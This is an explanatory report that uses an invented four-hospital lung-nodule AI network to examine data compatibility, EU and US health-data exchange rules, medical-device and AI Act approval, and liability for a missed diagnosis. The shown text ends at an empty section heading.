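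A valid DICOM file can still be unsuitable for training. Suppose a German hospital stores chest CTs as 1 mm slices and an Indian hospital stores them as 5 mm slices. CT scanners measure density on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Healthy lung is around −850 and a solid nodule is around 30.

A solid nodule 4 mm across fills several German slices and shows its true density in the middle ones. In an Indian slice, it takes up at most four fifths of the thickness, and the scanner averages it with the lung around it:

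0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−850) = −146

If the nodule falls evenly across two slices, its density in each drops to about −498. It then looks like a faint, hazy spot, which radiologists treat as a different kind of finding. The file normally records the slice thickness, so the hospitals can check for this problem before training. Software can cut the thick slices into thinner ones, but it cannot restore the detail lost to averaging. The network would have to exclude such scans, accept a model that is weaker on small nodules, or ask the Indian hospital whether it still has the raw scanner data.

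Labels can differ just as much, in ways no format check would detect. If the Finnish radiologists mark every nodule of 3 mm or more and the German ones mark only those of 6 mm or more, a 4 mm nodule is a positive example in Finland and a negative one in Germany.

A written labelling protocol would help, but radiologists disagree even when they follow the same one. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato et al., 2011) describes a public collection of 1,018 chest CTs, each reviewed by four radiologists. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four agreed on only 928 (35%). The four hypothetical hospitals should therefore have their radiologists label a shared set of these scans, so that the network can measure how much they disagree before it trains a model on their labels.

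Zech and colleagues (2018) showed how a model can rely on differences between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, they trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. It rated a patient with pneumonia as more likely to have the disease than a patient without it 93.1% of the time on new images from those two institutions, but only 81.5% of the time on images from Indiana University.

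About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A neural network could identify an image's institution almost perfectly. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone would have scored 86.1%. Scanners alone don't explain the drop in Indiana, because the patients differed too. But the drop shows why a good average over the training hospitals is poor evidence of how well a model will work at another hospital.

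### The European exchange format

The EHDS will also require a common format for records used in treatment. The regulation's text at EU Monitor lists six priority categories: patient summaries, prescriptions, records of dispensed medicines, medical images with their reports, test results, and discharge reports. By 26 March 2027 the Commission must specify the European electronic health record exchange format for them, including data fields, coding systems and technical rules. Member states must then ensure that hospitals issue these data in that format. A hospital that receives them electronically for a patient's care must accept and be able to read them.

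The format is not final, and the Commission was asking for feedback on it in early December, according to ICT&health's *EU consultatie over technische EHDS-specificaties* (2026). In *15(1) Implementing Act*, the training firm Ringholm considers it very likely that the format will be based on FHIR guides from HL7 Europe. For imaging, these cover the radiologist's report and a "manifest", an index that lets another hospital find and retrieve the images. Ringholm lists three possible technical forms for the manifest and says the choice is undecided, so the nodule network should not build its image exchange around any one of them yet.

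The regulation is very general. HL7 Europe's *EU Health Data API* explains that it requires a record system to provide access to data in the exchange format, and that a technical specification has to turn this requirement into a precise interface that programmers can build. HL7 Europe (2026) and IHE's European branch put the guides for that interface and for imaging reports to a vote in March.

The format must also support unstructured data, so depending on the final specification, a hospital might comply with a discharge report written largely in free text, which is hard to use for training AI. The EHDS rules on data quality, also due by March 2027, could do more for AI than the format, because they will cover the consistency and completeness of what hospitals record.

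### Certifying record systems

Every electronic record system sold in the EU will need two standard software components. One sends and receives priority data in the exchange format, and the other logs who has accessed the data. The manufacturer tests these components, draws up technical documents and attaches a CE marking to declare that the system complies. No outside body normally approves the system before sale, but market surveillance authorities can intervene later.

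Manufacturers have to be ready in stages. The Norwegian Medical Association (Legeforeningen, 2025) expects systems to handle prescriptions and patient summaries by 2028–2029, and images, laboratory results and discharge reports by 2030–2031. The invented software company does not make record systems, but if it advertised its nodule detector as compatible with the standard components, the EHDS would require it to prove that the detector meets the requirements for those components.

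A certified system should let the German and Finnish hospitals export creatinine results with a code and a unit in the same fields, but it will not make their radiologists use the same size threshold for nodules.

### MyHealth@EU and the rules on identity

MyHealth@EU is the EU's infrastructure for sending records to a doctor treating a patient from another member state. Suppose a German patient falls ill in Helsinki in 2032. The Finnish hospital asks Finland's national contact point for the patient's earlier scans. That contact point forwards the request to its German counterpart, which returns the scans in the exchange format.

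The countries can keep their own coding systems for internal use. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2083 av 18. september 2026 om MyHealth@EU* (2026) explains that the Commission will provide a central terminology service, through which member states supply translations between their codes and the exchange format's. A contact point must pass technical tests and a compliance check before it exchanges data, and all contact points should use the same release of the requirements.

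Exchanging patient summaries and prescriptions becomes compulsory on 26 March 2029. Exchanging images, test results and discharge reports becomes compulsory on 26 March 2031. Slides by Raffaelli (2026), of the European Commission, show that 17 member states and Norway were already connected to the exchange system in March 2026. Finland was among them, while Germany was still joining. The system then carried only patient summaries and prescriptions, so it offers little experience with images.

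A correctly formatted record is still dangerous if it belongs to another patient, and records are harder to match across borders because member states use different numbers to identify patients. A regulation of 21 September 2026, summarised in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2099 av 21. september 2026* (2026), requires each country to decide which identification data to use for cross-border care. Patients will be able to store these data in their European Digital Identity Wallet, an official app, and share them with a hospital abroad.

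The hospital must identify the patient and prove its own staff's identity before it requests anything. EU law requires electronic identification to reach at least the "substantial" level of assurance, and the stricter "high" level from 26 March 2030 for patients and 26 March 2032 for health professionals. The regulation becomes binding on 26 March 2029, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa aprueba el uso de la identidad digital para unificar los historiales* (2026).

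MyHealth@EU is for treating patients, so the nodule network cannot use it to collect training scans. The network could still benefit from it, because hospitals that have mapped their codes for cross-border care can reuse much of that work when they prepare records for research.

### Exchange and certification in the United States

The main American framework is TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement. This voluntary, federally backed agreement connects approved health information networks, so that a hospital on one network can request a patient's records from a hospital on another. It serves purposes such as treatment, payment, public health and patients' access to their own records. The hypothetical American hospital would need another way to get scans for training an AI model.

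The federal government also certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals that use uncertified systems risk lower payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Certification has required a FHIR interface for several years. The American hospital and its European partners therefore share an underlying standard, but they use separate FHIR guides, so a system certified in the United States will not automatically produce the European format.

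A deregulatory American rule known as HTI-5 was due for publication on 28 October 2026. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for record-system vendors, welcomed several adjustments to certification. It noted that the agency had deferred its proposed changes to the information-blocking rules, which for now still forbid vendors and hospitals to obstruct the sharing of records without good reason.

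### How Open Medical Inference routes a request

Remote inference combines most of these standards in one exchange. Germany's Open Medical Inference project shows how this can work. Suppose the invented German hospital wants to send a chest CT to the software company's server, and both have joined the system that Pelka and colleagues describe:

1. The company's gateway enters the nodule model in a central registry, with a description of the service and its current workload.
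2. The hospital's software searches the registry for chest CT services and selects one, perhaps the one with the shortest queue.
3. It checks the patient's consent and the hospital's access rules. It then collects the clinical data through FHIR and the images through DICOMweb. If the image archive is too old for DICOMweb, an adapter translates.
4. It pseudonymises and encrypts the data and sends them to the company's gateway.
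5. The gateway checks that the hospital may use the service, passes the scan to the model and returns the finding.

The hospital uses the registry to find the service but sends the scan directly to the company. Pelka and colleagues also plan a standard way to state service terms, licence terms and data-sharing agreements. This could speed up contracting, but the hospital would still have to check that it is allowed to send the scan to that company and country.

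Some early users had trouble connecting older systems, but the adapter and technical support resolved this. One of the project's planned measures of success is the number of datasets that institutions exchange, but Pelka and colleagues do not report it.

The finding also needs a standard form. If the server returned only a picture with a red circle, a radiologist could understand it, but the hospital's software could not compare the nodule's size with next year's scan. IHE has one profile for requesting and tracking an AI analysis and another, called AI Results, for storing the output. A result stored under AI Results might describe a solid 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe and include its outline, a link to the exact images, and the name and version of the algorithm. The version is essential if somebody later discovers a fault in the model.

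Open Medical Inference is developing its own FHIR framework for reporting AI results. A hospital that receives results in this format and another will have to convert one into the other. The invented company should therefore agree on the output format with its customers before building the product.

### One standard or several translations

Common standards save more work as a network grows. If n hospitals each use a different format and translate directly, they need n × (n − 1) translations, counting each direction separately. With a common format, each hospital needs only one translation into it and one out of it, or 2n in all. That is 8 instead of 12 for four hospitals, and 54 instead of 702 for 27 countries.

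Voluntary agreement has been slow to make records and images compatible between hospitals. Januário recommends clear timelines and incentives for standard templates. The US government wants to "kill the clipboard", meaning the paper forms that patients fill in at every visit. Burchell (2026) argues in *From pledges to progress* that this will take more than voluntary commitments from individual developers. She works for a vendor, Altera, and chairs the EHR Association, so her view comes from within the industry that has to build the software.

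Doctors worry about who will do the recording. CPME's *Feedback on Commission Implementing Regulation on MyHealth@EU* (2026), from the Standing Committee of European Doctors, points out that requirements that seem technical will directly shape clinical use. Legeforeningen wants to limit structured fields that disrupt doctors' thinking and work, and doesn't want doctors to have to record items that benefit only secondary use.

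This objection is strong for medical AI. A radiologist treating a patient needs to describe a nodule but seldom needs to trace its outline, because tracing mainly helps train a model. A network that needs outlines should pay people to draw them instead of adding another compulsory field to the radiologist's report. A fixed standard also becomes outdated, so Ringholm suggests adopting a new release every 18 months to two years, but each release would mean new work for every vendor.

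The EU has chosen a sensible compromise for treatment records, which are translated into a common exchange format when they cross a border. Translation still loses information, as the nodule code shows, but hospitals do not have to replace all their internal codes at once.

The invented network could apply a similar rule and require only the information that nobody can reconstruct later. A program can convert mg/dL to µmol/L at any time, but it cannot reliably infer a missing unit. The four hospitals should therefore have to keep the unit, the original code, the slice thickness and the size threshold for labelling, and could map everything else as each study requires. Before the first training round, they could convert the same 50 made-up patient records and compare the results. These records contain no personal data, so the hospitals could do this while waiting for their approvals.

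## Getting the shared model approved as a medical device

Compatible records let the hospitals train the nodule model, but radiologists cannot simply start using it on patients. Software that finds signs of disease is a medical device in the EU, the United States and India, so someone must take responsibility for it and obtain approval in each place. In the invented network, the software company will do this. The model must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) as soon as the company supplies it in the EU, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will generally apply from 2 August 2028.

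### When diagnostic software is a device

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease. The label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation help show what the manufacturer intends. The shared model becomes a device when the company offers it for finding nodules in patients, not while the hospitals are still training it and measuring its accuracy on old scans. A "research only" notice gives little protection if radiologists copy the findings into their reports.

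The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Hogan Lovells' *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices* explains that Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. It rises to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Because a missed nodule can delay cancer treatment and a false alarm can lead to a biopsy, the invented company should plan for at least class IIb and ask its assessor early whether it would require class III.

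A notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a member state, must assess any device in class IIa or above. It examines the manufacturer's quality management, technical documents and clinical evidence before the manufacturer may attach the CE marking. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* lists new time limits for notified bodies: 30 days to review an application, 120 for the quality audit, 90 to verify the product and 20 to issue the certificate. Done one after another, these steps would take up to 260 days, not counting pauses while the manufacturer answers questions. The limits will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, so the manufacturer may benefit from waiting until then to sign.

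### One manufacturer for a model with many makers

The manufacturer is the body that makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. The MDR has no counterpart to the GDPR's joint controllers, and a hospital does not become a manufacturer by contributing scans. The hypothetical company is the manufacturer because it packages the model and sells it under its own brand. If the research institute supplied the model to hospitals under its own name, it would be the manufacturer and would need a quality system, a clinical evaluation and staff to run both, which few research institutes have.

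The company depends on the institute for nearly everything it must tell the notified body about training. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, strengthens the company's position. A supplier of a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the provider, the AI Act's equivalent of the manufacturer. A supplier that breaks this duty can now be fined. The duty does not cover components that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the institute released the nodule model under such a licence, the company could use it but would have no statutory right to the training documents.

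### The in-house exemption

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution in the EU make and use its own device without a notified body or CE marking. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and the institution must run a suitable quality system, publish a declaration and review its clinical experience. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. The exemption does not cover industrial-scale production.

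The institution loses the exemption if it transfers the device to another legal entity. The German hospital could therefore train a nodule model on its own scans and use it in all its departments, but it could not give a copy to the Finnish hospital, even for free. The shared model fits the exemption badly because several legal entities build it and the institute sends it to all of them. A hospital that finishes the model locally might argue that it makes its own device, but that argument is weak if the parameters it receives already account for most of the model's performance.

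The MDR can apply even if the model stays on one server. Article 6 covers diagnostic services that a business offers at a distance to people or organisations in the EU, whether or not it charges for them. If the company ran the model in Boston and returned findings to Helsinki, the model would have to comply with the MDR even though no copy entered the EU. Two public hospitals that help each other without any commercial activity might fall outside Article 6, but the server's owner would then have to show that the device is still "used only within" its own institution. The network should not base its service on that interpretation.

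### The AI Act after Regulation 2026/1744

The shared nodule model is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act classes a medical device as high-risk if it is an AI system, or has one as a safety component, and the MDR requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that most AI devices are therefore high-risk, and that only a narrow group, such as certain class I devices, may not be. A true in-house device is probably not high-risk either, because no notified body assesses it.

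Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for devices by a year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It moved machinery out of the rules that apply directly, but left medical devices in. Once the rules apply, the invented company will need to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Hospitals, as deployers, will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model and monitor how it performs.

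Under the European Parliament and Council's rules, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, so the company will not need two separate approvals. The body can do this under its existing designation if an authority has confirmed its competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The company should ask its notified body whether it intends to apply, since switching bodies halfway through the assessment would delay approval by months.

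Two other provisions may reduce the work. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. Devices on the market before 2 August 2028 remain outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If the company sold its first copy in June 2028, it could keep selling the same version without meeting those rules. But systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and these may well include a product for public hospitals.

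This grace period gives manufacturers a reason not to improve their models. Suppose the company learned in 2029 that retraining would help patients with scarred lungs. If the retraining changed the design significantly, the company would have to meet the full AI Act immediately, but it could keep selling the weaker version without doing so. The network's contract should therefore require the company to release important improvements.

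Technical standards are also late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, covering quality management. Manufacturers that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply, so they still lack the easiest way to show that their data or accuracy is good enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the summer's amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only delayed the problem. That criticism is largely fair for medical devices, at least until the Commission decides which duties to limit.

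### The proposal to move devices out

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform of device law that would, among other changes, move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act would then no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements to device law, modelled on those in the AI Act. Hogan Lovells expects much of the AI Act's substance to return this way, so the reform would affect which laws a device must satisfy more than how it is designed.

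The proposal is still pending. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several member states supported a single framework for AI devices, while some wanted to give the Commission more power to set AI requirements. Parliament's public health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, which is a reason to read the warning with some care but not to dismiss it. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree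 a text with the Council.

Industry wants the move. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the MDR already sets rigorous requirements, and that a second layer of requirements adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that detects cancer in pathology images. The manufacturer must already prove the software's clinical validity and monitor it, so a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat the work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

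Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* argued the opposite in March 2026, when Parliament was considering the same move as part of the AI Act amendments. The paper, written by three academics, gives four reasons to keep devices under the AI Act. Nothing guarantees when safeguards would be added to device law or what they would cover. Device law does not fully address biased training data or unequal results between patient groups. It also mainly regulates manufacturers, while the AI Act places duties on hospitals too. Finally, spreading AI rules over several product laws would add complexity rather than remove it.

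MedTech Europe has a point about duplicate documents, but its example overstates the problem, because the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the device assessment. Health Action International's argument about timing is weaker now that the AI Act's own rules for devices start only in 2028. Its argument about hospitals is the strongest on either side, because a duty on hospitals to oversee and monitor AI has no obvious place in a law about manufacturers. Product requirements can move between laws with little loss, so legislators could meet both concerns by moving those requirements and keeping the deployers' duties in the AI Act.

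The invented company should keep preparing for August 2028, because it will probably need much the same evidence about its data and accuracy whichever law requires it.

### Proving data quality without seeing the data

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to develop it on training, validation and test data that are, among other things, relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This is difficult with federated learning because the provider never sees the scans, and neither law addresses the problem directly.

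Summary figures for the whole network are not enough. Suppose radiologists at the Indian hospital mislabelled 200 of its 1,000 scans and the other three hospitals made no mistakes. The network's error rate would be only 2%, but a fifth of the Indian hospital's labels would be wrong, and the model could perform badly on its patients.

The company can still support its application with evidence that each hospital produces locally. Each hospital could run the same program to count its scans by age group, sex, scanner, slice thickness and diagnosis. A radiologist from outside the hospital could re-read a random sample on site and report the disagreement rate. The company should also buy or license a test set that it can inspect itself, with scans from hospitals that took no part in training. None of this equals direct access to the hospitals' data, so the agreement needs to give the company and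 its notified body the right to visit each hospital and check the procedure.

Regulation 2026/1744 lets providers use sensitive data, including health data, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or gains access to the data. The company therefore cannot use this permission to collect scans from the four hospitals. A European hospital, as deployer, may be able to use the same permission to test the model on its own patients and send the company only the error rates for each group.

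This makes the manufacturer responsible for data it knows mainly through other people's statements. A notified body could reasonably refuse a file that contains only the hospitals' assurances, so the network should show the notified body the planned evidence before the first training round.

### Approval in the United States, the United Kingdom and India

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most image-analysis software through the 510(k) procedure. The company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on the market, and several nodule detectors could serve as the comparison. A new type of device with low to moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. A CE marking does not replace any of these.

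The company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the plan might allow retraining on new scans if sensitivity, the share of nodules the model finds, stays at or above 88% at every hospital. Suppose a new version improved from 92% to 95% at the German hospital and fell from 90% to 85% at the Indian one. If 40% of the network's nodules were in Germany and 10% in India, and sensitivity did not change elsewhere, the network's average would rise by 0.7 percentage points. The company still could not release the version under the plan, because sensitivity at the Indian hospital would be below 88%.

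If a British hospital bought the model, a third approval system would apply. Morgan Lewis describes draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which the government planned to adopt in December. They would let British approval bodies rely on assessments from the United States, Canada and Australia, but would add some British requirements. A separate consultation proposed recognising EU CE markings indefinitely. About 90% of the devices in use in Great Britain carry one, so refusing to recognise them would cause severe shortages. The hypothetical company should plan to use its European or American approval to enter Britain.

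India regulates software under its Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which sort devices into risk classes A to D. A foreign manufacturer needs an authorised agent in India and an import licence from the central regulator, CDSCO. The rules generally waive a local clinical investigation for devices with a certificate from an EU country, the United States, Australia, Canada or Japan. The waiver saves time, but it could let the model reach Indian hospitals on evidence gathered almost entirely from patients elsewhere.

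Regulators agree on principles more than on procedures. In 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published ten principles of good machine learning practice, including representative data, independent test sets and monitoring after release. The American, Canadian and British regulators had earlier published joint principles for change control plans. Neither document is binding, and neither provides a single approval valid in several countries. But a manufacturer can organise one technical file around them and add each country's forms, which is cheaper than starting again for each regulator.

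### Retraining and site versions

A federated network can produce a new model after every training round, but regulators approve a fixed version or a planned range of changes. The four hospitals should therefore separate research from release. They can keep training as often as they like, and the company can take one version a year through testing and any approval it needs.

In the EU, the company must get its notified body to approve substantial changes before it makes them. The AI Act will separately require a new assessment for substantial modifications. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, an exception that resembles the American change plan. The MDR has no equally explicit rule, so the company should agree in writing with its notified body which kinds of retraining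 count as substantial.

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical model.

| Change | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Company makes the viewer faster; findings stay the same | Company documents the change; usually no new review | Company documents the change; usually no new application |
| Company retrains the model for the same use | Prior approval if the change is substantial | No new application if an authorised plan covers it; otherwise often a new clearance |
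| Company tunes a version for one hospital | As for retraining, with tests for that version | Possible under a plan that describes local versions |
| Hospital retrains its own copy | Hospital may become the manufacturer | Hospital may become responsible for a new device |
| Model also estimates the risk of cancer | New assessment for the new purpose | New application |

A hospital that retrains its copy takes the most risk. If the retraining could affect the device's compliance, the hospital can become the manufacturer under the MDR and take on all of a manufacturer's duties. The Finnish hospital might try to use the in-house exemption, but it would have to explain why the company's product does not serve its patients well enough. It could do so with poor results from a careful local test. It would be easier to ask the company for a Finnish version, or for an alert threshold that the hospital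 may adjust within a range the notified body has reviewed.

Each site version also needs its own tests and monitoring, so the company should make one only where the gain justifies the extra work.

### General-purpose chatbots

Doctors can also paste a radiology report into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a diagnosis, but a good answer does not make the chatbot an approved device. Under the MDR, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends for it. A chatbot that its developer offers for writing, coding and general questions therefore normally falls outside the law. If the developer advertised the same chatbot for reading CT scans, it would be a medical device, and the developer would have to meet the MDR's requirements.

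This is a weakness in the law, because the patient's risk depends on how doctors use a product as well as on how a company describes it. But extending device law to every chatbot that can discuss symptoms would be impractical, so the responsibility falls largely on hospitals, which can decide what their staff may use.

A company that builds a diagnostic product on a chatbot takes on the manufacturer's duties for that product. The amended AI Act requires the original provider to help anyone who turns its system into a high-risk one, by supplying documents, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The invented network should check the chatbot's terms before using it to draft nodule reports, and should forbid staff from using an unapproved chatbot as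 a second reader.

### Why an approved model needs local tests

Even a model with the same accuracy everywhere can be useful in one hospital and nearly useless in another. Suppose the nodule model looks for nodules that need urgent follow-up. Its sensitivity is 90%, and so is its specificity, the share of patients without such a nodule whom it correctly clears. The chance that a positive result is right also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have such a nodule:

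share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows the result for 1,000 patients at each of two invented hospitals.

| | Specialist lung clinic | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 1% |
| Patients with an urgent nodule | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
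| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | about 8% |

Radiologists at the general hospital would check 11 false alerts for every correct one, and might soon start to ignore the alerts. For half of its alerts there to be correct, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1%. A stricter alert threshold could raise specificity, but the model would usually miss more nodules. Each hospital has to choose a threshold that suits its own patients and staffing.

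In practice, a model's sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals. In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that central review cannot ensure good performance in every setting, especially in poorly equipped clinics unlike the hospitals where developers build their models. He adds that much medical AI may never undergo central review. He wants hospitals and clinics to evaluate and oversee the AI they use, with public support.

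The main difficulty is capacity, which Price recognises. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, a hospital needs 100 patients with an urgent nodule. The specialist clinic would find them among 1,000 scans, but the general hospital would need 10,000, and radiologists would have to label the scans reliably. Small hospitals cannot do this for every product they buy. Local evaluators also usually cannot see a manufacturer's confidential files, and a hospital that helped to build a model has an interest in finding that it works.

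Central approval is better suited to checking the software's design, the manufacturer's quality system and the main clinical evidence, because having every hospital repeat that work would be wasteful. It cannot replace a test on local patients. Price therefore makes a convincing case for adding local oversight, but a much less convincing one for relying on it alone.

A federated network is unusually well placed to do both. The hypothetical institute could send each hospital the same test program, which would run the approved model in the background for three months without showing radiologists the results, and collect only the error counts. The Indian hospital would get the evaluation that Price wants without having to design it. If the model produced too many false alerts there, the hospital could refuse to use it in patient care, even if the model had a valid licence.

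## Determining who is liable when a shared diagnosis is wrong

Approval and local testing reduce the number of wrong diagnoses, but some patients will still suffer harm and want compensation. A shared model complicates compensation because a mistake in one country can injure a patient in another. In the hypothetical nodule network, a Finnish patient would probably not have to sue, because Finland's patient insurance pays first. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the software company. A claim against the hospital whose data led to the mistake would be the hardest to win.

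### The missed nodule

Suppose the company, which is based in Germany, supplies the shared model to the Finnish hospital in January 2029. In March a patient there has a chest CT that shows a 9 mm nodule beside an old tuberculosis scar. The model does not mark the nodule and the radiologist does not report it. Fourteen months later, another scan shows lung cancer that has spread. Treatment costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering come to €300,000.

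The company investigates and suspects the training labels. Radiologists at the Indian hospital had mislabelled 200 of its 1,000 scans, often recording nodules beside scars as scar tissue. The other hospitals had few scans of scarred lungs, so these labels may have trained the model to ignore such nodules.

| Possible defendant | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have reported the nodule, and earlier treatment would have prevented the harm | In Finland the employer normally pays, and an employee who was only slightly careless owes nothing |
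| Finnish hospital | Its staff were careless, or it used the model carelessly, for example without a local test | Few, since patient insurance covers most such claims |
| Indian hospital | It owed a duty to patients elsewhere, labelled scans carelessly, and thereby caused the miss | The labels are in India, and careful radiologists also disagree about nodules |
| Research institute | It was careless in checking or releasing the model, or the model was a defective component | It may never have seen the Indian hospital's individual updates |
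| Software company | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm; carelessness is irrelevant | One missed nodule does not prove a defect |
| Remote specialist, if the hospital consulted one | The specialist read the scan carelessly, and a correct reading would have prevented the harm | Two countries' professional rules and insurance may be involved |

### Finnish patient insurance

Healthcare providers in Finland must insure against patient injuries. Under the Patient Insurance Act (Finlex, *Potilasvakuutuslaki*, 2019), all claims go to the Patient Insurance Centre. The Centre pays if an experienced professional would have examined or treated the patient differently and so probably avoided the injury. It also pays if a faulty medical device probably caused the injury. The provision does not mention software, but an approved diagnostic model is legally a medical device, so injuries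 caused by a faulty one should be covered.

People call this no-fault insurance because the patient does not have to show that anyone was to blame. But the insurance would probably pay nothing if even experienced radiologists would have missed the nodule and the model had no defect, or if the cancer was already incurable in March.

Claims for diagnostic errors are routine in Finland. Hirvensalo, Rämö and colleagues counted 2,550 compensated diagnostic delays over six years (*Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of compensated patient injuries in Finland*, 2026). Around 50 a year concerned cancer, and lung tumours were among the most common. Patients must claim within three years of learning of the injury, and normally within ten years of the injury itself. According to the insurer If, payments for personal injury have no maximum.

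Once the Centre has paid, it takes over the patient's right to claim from whoever caused the injury. It can recover from the radiologist, or from the Finnish hospital whose insurance paid, only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This limit does not protect the company, the institute or the Indian hospital. The patient would therefore have the money while the Centre and the network argued over who should bear the cost.

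Finland's patient insurance scheme covers treatment abroad only if Finnish public healthcare sent the patient there, according to EU-healthcare.fi's *Dissatisfaction with treatment, patient injuries and patient insurance in Finland*. A patient misdiagnosed in Germany with the same model would have to prove a treatment error. If the error was gross and of a kind that could cause the injury, German law presumes that it did.

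### The claim against the manufacturer

The Centre would most likely pursue the software company under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can be injured parties under it, but an organisation that has taken over an injured person's rights can also claim.

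Under the Directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it on the supplier's server, but information is not. The Indian hospital's labels are probably information, in which case supplying them would not make the hospital a manufacturer. However, a "component" can be any intangible item integrated into a product, so a claimant could argue that the labels became part of the model.

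A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the preamble, failed to do so. But a nodule detector with a sensitivity of 90% misses one nodule in ten even when it works as promised, so a single miss does not prove a defect. If an expert tested the model on 100 scans, each showing a nodule beside a scar, and it found only 45 of the nodules, that would be strong evidence of a defect, and a warning in the instructions would not be enough to make the product safe.

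The claimant can ask the court to order disclosure after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's rules on training data could count, as could a missing logging function that the law requires.
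- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity. The company can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that the model finds nodules beside scars as reliably as other nodules.

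### Components, changes and defences

The institute could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, because the company built its product around the institute's model. The Centre could then claim the full €300,000 from either the company or the institute, and whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the company or the institute owes to the patient, or to the Centre in the patient's place.

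The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If the institute published the model on those terms, only the company would be liable for defects in it. The exemption would not apply if the institute licensed the model to the company for €100,000 a year.

A hospital that substantially modifies the model outside the company's control and then puts it into service commercially is liable as the manufacturer of the new version, unless it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not change. This would be hard to prove after retraining, which usually alters parameters throughout a model. A public hospital cannot assume that its work is non-commercial, since the preamble includes products made for publicly funded services.

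The company could defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. States may exclude this defence. Finland's bill excludes it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, while Germany's keeps it. A consultation by Oikeusministeriö (2026), the Finnish Ministry of Justice, shows that excluding the defence would continue Finland's existing policy. The defence would probably fail here because testing the model on scarred lungs could have revealed the problem.

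### Progress towards national law

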